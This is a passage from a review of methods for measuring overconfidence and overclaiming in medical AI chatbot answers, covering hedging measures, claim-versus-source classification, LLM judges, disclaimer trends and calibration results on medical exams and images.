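If readers' scores have mean m and variance v, the concentration is m(1 − m)/v − 1. If readers give one phrase an average score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the concentration is 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, so α is 14 and β is 6. For another phrase with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.30, the concentration is only about 1.3. Both phrases would get the same single score, but the second would leave some patients nearly certain and others very doubtful.

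In this work, three small language models stand in for readers, and each scores every statement three times. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected. This is encouraging, but the prompt included examples of human-rated phrases from the same research, which probably made the task easier. The spread of the nine scores also reflects disagreement between models, which may differ from disagreement between patients.

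The overconfidence gap depends only on the mean. The concentration is more useful for finding phrases that patients interpret so differently that a developer should replace them.

### Do hedges track errors?

Even an accurate measure of how confident an answer sounds may reveal little about whether it is right, because models' hedging often doesn't match their errors. When Tao and colleagues asked a range of models plain questions, the wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC only slightly above 0.5 for most models. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 for GPT-5. An auditor can't apply this instruction to a log, because the models had already given patients their answers without it.

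In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase such as "likely" or "highly uncertain" for each. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but their phrases did not reliably change in step with the numbers, especially when describing uncertainty. Giving the models the key statistics directly didn't fix this. So even when a model has a usable probability, its wording may not convey it.

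The evidence from medicine is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, hedging in the system's written reasoning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.792, about as well as consistency did on the same reasoning. Hedging in the brief final diagnosis was less informative. Patients usually see an answer rather than the full reasoning, so the result for reasoning may not apply to what they read.

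In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Of these questions, 45 mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented treatment protocol. Among answers to those 45 questions, 1 of 50 hedged answers contained a clinically serious error, compared with 59 of 175 unhedged ones. At first sight, this suggests that hedging is highly protective.

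Most of that difference comes from how Allaf and Ozcan defined endorsement. They counted an answer as endorsing a fabricated protocol only if it contained no hedge, so hedged answers could hardly ever qualify. Of the 65 answers that met the other conditions, they counted 57 and excluded 8 only because those 8 contained a hedge. They acknowledge this circularity and test hedging again on wrong numbers, such as an incorrect force for moving a tooth, which they had defined without reference to hedging. They found such errors in 1 of 57 hedged answers (1.8%) and 6 of 443 unhedged ones (1.4%).

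Allaf and Ozcan conclude that, on this evidence, hedging does not predict clinical consequence, but seven errors are too few to be sure. There was one error in 57 hedged answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. Their warning about circularity is more valuable than the null result, and it applies directly to monitoring. If graders mark a wrong answer more leniently because it says "possibly", the hedge affects both the confidence score and the accuracy score, which makes the gap between them hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by telling the models that score confidence to ignore whether a statement is true, and telling the grader to ignore the hedges.

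Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the details of 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. They varied whether the patient was afraid of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm alone. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedges per 100 words when the patient feared treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone. Its answers were about 98 words long, so this is a difference of roughly one hedge in every three answers. It agreed with the hospital's specialists 73% of the time in both cases, so the firmer wording did not come with better advice.

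Each figure comes from 335 answers, five for each patient. Even if a patient's five answers were no more informative than one, the difference would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real. But the analysis compares two kinds of fear and includes no calm patients, so it doesn't establish that anxiety itself makes the model hedge less.

In the same study, an auditor who relied on hedge counts would have overlooked most of a change in how much guidance patients got. Claude Opus 4.6 did not commit to a recommendation for 4 of the 67 patients when they were calm, 7 when they feared leaving the aneurysm untreated and 13 when they feared treatment. The number of non-committal answers nearly doubled between the two kinds of fear, but hedges per 100 words rose only from 1.55 to 1.68.

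### How readers interpret the wording

A confidence score should reflect how confident an answer sounds to readers, which depends on more than hedges. A list of hedging words would miss the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found, and it might count "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" equally, although the first influences readers more.

The language of an answer also matters. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw the opening words of AI answers to hard geography questions, in that language and in English, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Across the four languages, they relied on the AI about 65% of the time when the opening words expressed strong certainty.

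The models hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases were weak. But people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese. They also relied on 79% of the Japanese answers that expressed strong certainty, compared with 66% in English. A scoring model trained on English ratings would therefore rate a Japanese chatbot as more cautious than its users perceive it to be.

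Rathi and colleagues multiply these reliance rates by the share of strongly worded answers to a general knowledge exam that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives a 7.5% risk of relying on a wrong answer in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from other questions, so the exact percentages mean little for health. The method is still useful to an auditor because it counts harm only when an answer is both wrong and convincing.

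### Which measure to use

| Measure | Extra work for 10,000 logged answers | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Requested score | 10,000 calls, or almost none if built in | Products that show the score to users |
| Token probability | None, if the supplier provides it | Ranking short or multiple-choice answers for review |
| Agreement across five runs | 40,000 more answers | Finding doubtful answers in a sample |
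| Hedges per 100 words | Very little | A rough check for sudden changes in style |
| Model trained on human ratings | Very little | Tracking how confident answers sound to readers |

A model trained on human ratings is the best choice for monitoring systemic overconfidence in a chatbot that shows no confidence scores, because it can cover every answer and measures something patients see. Its random errors largely cancel out, and a consistent error is less harmful when the aim is to detect change. If the model rates every answer five points too high, the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is five points too large every month, but a three-point rise still shows up as three points. This works only if the auditor keeps the same scoring model throughout and its error doesn't change with the chatbot's style.

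The absolute size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is much less certain, mainly because it depends on how answers with no hedges are scored. Yeh and colleagues instruct their models to score an unhedged statement near 100. Under that rule, a chatbot that never hedges and is right 80% of the time has a gap of about 20 points. If the auditor scored unhedged statements at 90 instead, the gap would be 10 points. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on unhedged answers even more than on answers that stress their certainty, which favours the higher score. A published gap is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the score given to unhedged statements.

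Measuring how often repeated answers to the same question agree can also help detect possible overconfidence before anyone grades the answers. If the wording in a sample scores 95% for confidence on average but repeated answers agree only 70% of the time, the chatbot probably sounds surer than it should. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't show that its confidence is justified.

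## How can claims that outrun their evidence be counted?

An answer can overclaim even if it is true. Suppose one small study finds that people with diabetes who took a certain drug had fewer strokes, and a chatbot cites it as evidence that the drug prevents strokes. If later trials show that the drug does prevent strokes, a grader who checks the answer against current knowledge will mark it correct. The chatbot still overclaimed, because it treated an association as a cause and applied a finding about people with diabetes to everyone.

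A claim can also be wrong without going beyond its evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a list of 395 medical practices that were standard until a trial overturned them. Before the trial, a chatbot could have faithfully reported the evidence for one of these practices and still been wrong. Overstated claims are rarely outright false, as James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe of machine-learning papers in *RIGOURATE*, so a count of errors will miss most of them.

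Overclaiming needs its own measure. The usual method is to split an answer into claims, pair each claim with its source, and classify any way the claim goes beyond that source.

### Four ways to fall short of a source

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, applied this method to 14 models. The models answered 222 synthetic questions, which GPT-4o mini had written from four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question, along with an instruction to attach a short word-for-word quote to each claim. The scoring had three steps:

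1. A program removed the quotes and split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. The program paired each quote with the nearest claim before it and checked that the quote really appeared in the guideline.
3. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the question, the claim and its quotes, decided how much of the claim the quotes supported, and classified any shortfall.

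The judge chose from four classes. In the table, the example of an unsupported addition is a shortened claim from Claude Opus 5, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Class | Quote from the source | Claim in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength inflation | It is reasonable to consider drug A | Patients should take drug A |
| Scope inflation | Drug A benefits adults with diabetes | Drug A benefits adults |
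| Causal upgrade | Use of drug A was associated with fewer strokes | Drug A prevents strokes |
| Unsupported addition | Low-dose aspirin reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia | Low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks of pregnancy, reduces the risk of pre-eclampsia |

The judge first checks whether the claim's point appears in the quote. If it doesn't, the judge records an unsupported addition, however forceful the claim sounds, because a claim can only overstate a point that its quote makes. If a claim overstates one point and adds another, the judge records the overstatement. If several kinds of overstatement apply, the judge records only one, giving priority to causal upgrades, then scope, then strength. Each claim therefore counts once, and the figure for strength inflation leaves out claims that also widened the scope.

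These are the results for two of the models, counting only claims with at least one genuine quote:

| Result | Claude Opus 5 (645 claims) | GPT-5.4 (527 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength inflation | 40 (6.2%) | 14 (2.7%) |
| Scope inflation | 9 (1.4%) | 9 (1.7%) |
| Causal upgrade | 5 (0.8%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Unsupported addition | 347 (53.8%) | 98 (18.6%) |
| Fully supported | 244 (37.8%) | 405 (76.9%) |

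Adding up the three kinds of overstatement gives 8.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.6% for GPT-5.4.

Causal upgrades are probably rare here because a claim can only be put in this class if its quote reports an association, and guidelines mostly contain recommendations. The low count is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot summarising observational studies would rarely make this error.

### Why most unsupported additions are not exaggerations

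More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims contained something its quotes did not cover, but usually the model had read the supporting evidence in the guideline and quoted too little of it. For these claims, Zhang and colleagues had the judge search the sections that the model had read for a passage supporting the whole claim. The judge found one in 316 of 345 cases (92%) for Claude Opus 5, and in 87% to 98% of cases for the other models.

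Some quotes didn't support the whole claim, partly because the instructions asked for a short quote. Asking instead for a quote that supports every point of the claim raised the share of fully supported claims by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Long sentences are also harder to support fully because they make more points for a quote to cover. The quotes fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 or more.

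Missing quotes still make it harder for a clinician to check an answer quickly. But the 29 cases in which the judge found no support in anything Claude Opus 5 had read are a more relevant measure of overclaiming. They make up 4.5% of its cited claims, and some of them may also be true.

### How far to trust the judge

Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%. They checked only whether the quotes supported all, part or none of the claim, not the type of shortfall, which LLM judges disagree on most.

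| Judge | Strength inflation, Claude Opus 5 | Strength inflation, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40 (6.2%) | 14 (2.7%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 22 (3.4%) | 5 (0.9%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 20 (3.1%) | 15 (2.8%) |

With DeepSeek as the judge, Claude Opus 5 inflated the strength of claims more than twice as often as GPT-5.4, but with Grok as the judge, the difference almost disappeared. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two models, or for quoting 6.2% as the rate at which Claude Opus 5 exaggerates.

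### The choice of source changes the count

In this design each model selected its own quotes, so it could quote the most favourable sentence in a guideline and leave out a caveat that appeared later. A claim can therefore match its quote and still be stronger than the evidence as a whole supports.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often conclusions outran their evidence in long reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web. For each main conclusion, one model searched all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. The researchers treated a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, 25% to 27% of conclusions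 from GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These were general research questions rather than health questions, and the judge was probably too harsh, since a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. Even so, the rates are far above those for the guideline answers, probably partly because this method checks for the caveats.

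The AI had often never seen the caveats. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both relied on search snippets for the rest. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced the share much less.

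*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, a 2026 study of one language model and one publisher's journals, found that in some fields the model read the main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. An auditor who checks claims against abstracts will therefore tend to find fewer overclaims than one who checks them against discussion sections.

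### Broad generalisations in summaries

The most widely quoted figure on overclaiming comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, the newest of which were ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so all ten are now old. Human coders marked a text as generalised if it stated any result in at least one of three ways:

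- as a rule without numbers or limits, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- in the present tense;
- as a recommendation.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. An odds ratio of 4.85 corresponds to a smaller ratio between the percentages of summaries that generalised. For example, if 30% of the expert summaries had contained a broad generalisation, the AI's share would be about 68%, a little over twice as high.

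Another problem is that the measure depends heavily on tense. The paper breaks down the results by type for the four models tested first. For each of these models and every prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralised exactly matches the number that changed from past to present tense. This largely follows from the definitions, because a rule without numbers counts only if it is in the present tense, and recommendations normally are too.

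Some of these changes are harmless. A trial found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Others matter a great deal. A study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The second change turns an association into a causal claim, but the score counts both changes equally.

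Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as the standard and did not judge whether its generalisations were warranted. That is reasonable for a summary but less so for an answer to a patient, who wants to know what the results mean now. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also found that laypeople, scientists and two language models interpreted unquantified statements differently, so a sentence may overclaim to a patient but not to a cardiologist.

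Two of the 2025 findings are still useful. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction helps. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem was not universal.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test. It measures changes in certainty in single sentences rather than generalisation in summaries, so it isn't a strict replication. Five models, several of them small versions of current ones, rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

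Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of the medical sentences after one round of paraphrasing and in 40% after five. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker, so the rates for ordinary reports may differ.

Belem and colleagues compared the judge with 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, so it can be used to estimate how often sentences overclaim across a large set, but not to settle whether a particular sentence does.

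### Asking a model to grade the evidence

Counting these claims would take much less work if a model could state how strong the evidence for each one is. Tayebi Arasteh tested this with 22 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, smaller than the leading commercial systems. He compiled 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. He showed each model a claim without its source and asked for the grade.

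The models' stated grades were right a median of 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Six models gave no usable grades, for example because they graded nearly every claim the same. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help.

Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple linear classifier to predict the grade from each model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the claim. The classifier was right 47% of the time. A program that always answered "low" would have scored 49%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The classifier's AUROC of 0.72 is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the grade.

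Most of that information seems to come from wording. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claim reached an AUROC of 0.79, and adding the activations made it worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation-based classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. The classifier had apparently learned how certain sources phrase their claims, which helps little with a chatbot that phrases everything in its own style.

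The test was also harder than it sounds because about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, where a claim's grade depended on how rigorous its trial was compared with the others. A sentence such as "the drug reduced pain" doesn't include that information, so a doctor who saw only the sentence would struggle too. The study is a good reason not to rely on grades that these models state from memory, but it doesn't show how well a current model would do with the source in front of it. Where a guideline prints a grade next to a recommendation, an auditor can look that up instead.

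### Disclaimers, a trend that no single answer reveals

Medical disclaimers can also be counted, without checking answers against a source. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models from five developers, three times each, and searched the answers for disclaimers. A disclaimer had to state that the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with one fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025. No single answer would have revealed this change, because about three in four answers from the 2022 models also had no disclaimer.

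The two figures make the trend look smoother than it is. Sharma and colleagues asked all the questions between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released, and the only model from 2022 was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year differed widely. Of the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

The overall disclaimer rate also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Mental health made up a fifth of the questions. If it had made up a tenth, with the other topics' shares growing equally, the same model's overall rate would have been about 19.5% instead of 26.3%.

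A disclaimer count does not measure calibration, because a disclaimer describes the speaker rather than the claim. "I am not a doctor, but this is certainly a migraine" contains a disclaimer but still expresses certainty. If a chatbot dropped every disclaimer while its stated confidence and accuracy stayed the same, its overconfidence gap would not change. On medical images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The definition of a disclaimer also excludes advice to consult a doctor, so a developer who replaced "I am not a doctor" with "please see your doctor" would appear to have removed a safeguard. Sharma and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the decline in disclaimers is linked to overconfidence.

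### Which counts could serve as a routine indicator

The best candidate is the share of sourced claims that state a finding more strongly than the source does, apply it more widely, or turn an association into a cause. It measures overclaiming directly, and an auditor can read the flagged claims to see what went wrong. If this share is normally 3%, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% needs about 750 claims from before the change and 750 from after it. At three claims per answer, roughly what Claude Opus 5 wrote, that is about 250 answers from each period, or more if errors tend to cluster within answers.

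The auditor has to keep the judge, its instructions and the rule for choosing sources fixed. People also need to check a sample of the judge's classifications so that the auditor can correct the rate for the judge's mistakes. The auditor must also report how many claims had a usable quote. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one for only 195 of its 345 claims, and a rate based on those 195 doesn't cover the other 150. With these precautions, the rate can go on a control chart like any other error rate.

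A count of overstated claims treats changing "may" to "should" the same as changing "may" to "must", although the second overstates more. James and colleagues instead score each claim from 0 to 1 for how far it overstates its evidence, which would let an auditor track severity as well. They developed the score on 10,641 claims from machine-learning papers, so it would need testing on medical answers before auditors use it.

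Simple word rules are a useful supplement and take as little computation as hedge counts. The automated review system in *meta-pipe* (2026) scans its drafts for 12 patterns, including "proves" or "clearly" next to an uncertain result, "caused" in a sentence about an observational study, and "no difference" when the studies were too small to find one. A program can find words like "proves" without context, but the other patterns require information about the study. A sudden rise in words like "proves" after an update would be a good reason to send more answers to the judge.

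Unsupported additions are worth tracking separately because they indicate how easily clinicians can check the answers. Their rate is sensitive to the prompt and varies between runs. In three identical runs, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that had a genuine quote and full support was 37%, 43% and 43%, so a six-point change may be only run-to-run variation. Counting disclaimers is easy and suits a developer whose policy requires them, because the count will quickly show if an update has removed them.

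## How overconfident are current models on medical questions?

On written medical questions, recent models from the large developers range from slightly underconfident to about 15 percentage points overconfident. Small open models can be far more overconfident, and one older model was overconfident by 49 points. The same model can look well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another, because stated confidence usually changes less between tests than accuracy does.

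### A frontier model in September 2026

In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, to give a probability for each answer option in four sets of medical questions. The model was overconfident on all four. The table gives its results at the default reasoning setting for the three larger sets; the fourth had only 34 cases.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points |
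|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (US licensing-style questions) | 1,373 | 82.7% | 97.3% | +14.6 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 500 | 78.2% | 92.3% | +14.1 |
| DiagnosisArena (difficult published cases) | 915 | 82.4% | 90.8% | +8.4 |

On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol gave 237 wrong answers and stated at least 90% confidence in 180 of them.

The 14.6-point gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary exam questions. MetaMedQA deliberately includes malformed questions and questions about a fictional organ, and for 162 of its questions the right choice is "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose this for only about 14 of them (8.6%). Its answers to the other 148 make up more than 60% of all its errors. On the remaining 1,211 questions it was right about 93% of the time. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, the overall mean of 97.3% puts its mean confidence on those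 1,211 questions between about 97% and 100%. The gap on them was therefore between four and seven points, and the rest of the 14.6 came from answering questions that had no answer.

The PubMedQA gap is also hard to interpret, because some of GPT-6 Sol's errors may be reasonable disagreements. A human annotator matched the reference answers 78.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model did. But the model usually failed to recognise inconclusive evidence. It answered "maybe" to only about 14 of the 55 questions with that reference answer.

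Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho were mainly interested in Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to options the user supplies. Jev's gap on MetaMedQA was 6.3 points, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. But its confidence was no more useful for deciding which answers a doctor should check. Both models were right about 94% of the time on the half of their answers they were most confident in.

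Overconfidence may vary a lot between models from different developers. On questions that were not specifically medical, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of the two test conditions and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

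### Six models on the same 2,000 questions

Boie and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison of commercial models on medical questions in June 2026. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions, and put all 2,000 to six models. Each model first gave an answer with an explanation. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to rate the answer's "uncertainty" from 0 to 100, where 100 meant certain. This wording is confusing, but the fairly low calibration errors suggest that the models rarely read the scale backwards.

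| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Each ECE in the table averages 20 ECEs, one per specialty, each calculated from only 100 questions. Chance alone produces a positive ECE in samples that small, because the formula ignores the direction of each error. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would have an average ECE of about 0.02 if all 100 answers fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were split evenly among four. Averaging over specialties doesn't remove this effect. Much of the 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore be noise, but GPT-4o's 0.127 is too large to be mostly noise.

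Boie and colleagues claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong. This is partly right if the model is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate because confidence can't exceed 100%. An ECE of 0.10 therefore implies that at least 10% of answers are wrong, but not that the model stated high confidence in them. For example, a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right half the time also has an ECE of 0.10.

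Gemini 2.5 was wrong 9.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence was 99.8%, and it must have been nearly certain of almost every wrong answer. The true mean was probably a little lower because of noise in the ECE. Boie and colleagues could have settled this by publishing mean confidence, but they did not include it in their main results.

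### How many wrong answers are confident?

Counting confident errors directly is simpler. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 MedMCQA questions and five models, all now fairly old. It classed a wrong answer as unsafe if the model stated more than 80% confidence in it.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points | Confident and wrong, share of all answers |
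|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | +12.5 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | +19.5 | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | +15.8 | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | +48.9 | 49.8% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed by only about four points in accuracy, but GPT-4o gave about five times as many confident wrong answers. It was confident in five out of six of its errors, compared with one in five for GPT-5.

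GPT-5 answered 91.1% of MedMCQA questions correctly in Boie and colleagues' test and 82.8% in Tahermazandarani and colleagues'. With samples of 2,000 and 500, that difference is too large to be chance. The two teams sampled specialties differently, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for the answer and confidence score together rather than in two steps. If the choice of questions and prompt can change one model's accuracy by eight points, small differences between models in separate papers are weak evidence that one model is better.

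Tahermazandarani and colleagues also ran two tests of whether models become less confident when information is missing. The first added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" without removing any details, so it doesn't measure this. Accuracy barely changed, and confidence fell by only one to four points. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but every question was still as answerable as before, so keeping roughly the same confidence was right.

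The second test, which is more informative, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the new option for 38% of questions and GPT-5 for only 19%. But GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and it gave a confident wrong answer to 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's confidence scores therefore gave some warning that its answers were wrong, although it usually answered anyway.

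The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse. The questions contained enough information but the list left out the right answer, so "none of the above" would have been a more accurate choice. But a year later, GPT-6 Sol had an explicit "I don't know or cannot answer" option and still chose it for fewer than one in ten of the questions that called for it. This weakness could matter more in practice than a gap of a few points on ordinary exam questions, because patients often leave out important information.

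### Harder questions, similar confidence

Harder exams leave more room for a model to look overconfident. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on Spain's 2018 to 2025 entrance exams for medical specialty training. They were right 62% to 76% of the time, with a mean confidence of 91% to 99%. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Across 12 combinations of model, reasoning setting and prompt, accuracy ranged from 85% to 95%.

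Scores near the top of that range leave little room for overconfidence. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly can't be overconfident by more than five points, even if it states 100% confidence in every answer. All 12 combinations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, so calibration measured on these exams would mostly reflect confidence on questions that are easy for such models.

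Medical images are harder for current models, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger there. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reported an ECE of 0.34 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.44) for the first confidence score that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for each case. In Boie and colleagues' test of written questions, the same model had an ECE of 0.06, the lowest of any model tested. A hospital that chose the model for its written-test result would still have had little evidence of how far to trust its confidence on scans.

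On images, the confidence scores also barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested models on finding signs of a blocked heart artery in electrocardiograms. Gemini's mean confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used photos that people had taken of their own skin, which is closer to what patients do. When Gemini 3 Flash gave its highest confidence rating, five out of five, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. On a subset of 318 cases, the three models' average confidence in their first-choice diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2. Their confidence had almost no relation to how sure the dermatologists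 were about the same case (correlations between 0.05 and 0.18). The dermatologists also worked from photos, so disagreeing with them isn't always a mistake, but a useful confidence rating should at least be lower for cases that specialists find difficult.

A large calibration error on images may reflect underconfidence rather than overconfidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. The Claude model was very probably underconfident, because its Brier score was 0.10. If its confidence had been 25 points too high throughout, its accuracy could have been at most 75%, and at any accuracy from 25% to 75% its Brier score would have been at least 0.25.

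*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open models were strongly overconfident in both languages. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one fitted number to make the probabilities less extreme, removed most of their calibration error. When a model is overconfident by a similar amount on most questions, a developer can correct much of the error this way without retraining the model.

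Training a model on medical material did much less to reduce overconfidence. In the Spanish residency study, the stated confidence of MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma-3-27B, was 4.7 points lower than the original's, but its accuracy was also 2.3 points lower. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by only about two points, and the medical version was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither change helps a user decide which answers to doubt. A temperature fitted to exam questions will also leave the model overconfident if patients' questions are harder.

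### Differences between specialties and types of question

A model's average calibration error can hide large differences between medical fields. In Boie and colleagues' study, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) across six models ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. All six models answered the same 100 questions in each field, so an unusual set of questions would affect all of their results. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, and they suggest that ambiguous answers in preventive medicine may partly explain the difference. The threefold gap is a good reason to check preventive advice separately, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much worse chatbots' calibration is in that field.

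In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models, most of them older, on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and compared the results by specialty and question type. They mainly measured confidence by how much ten answers to the same question agreed, so their results describe consistency rather than the confidence a model states. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest, and questions asking for a definition were among the easiest. The medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B was the only model to get more than 70% of the procedure questions right, but it also had the worst calibration on them of the models compared.

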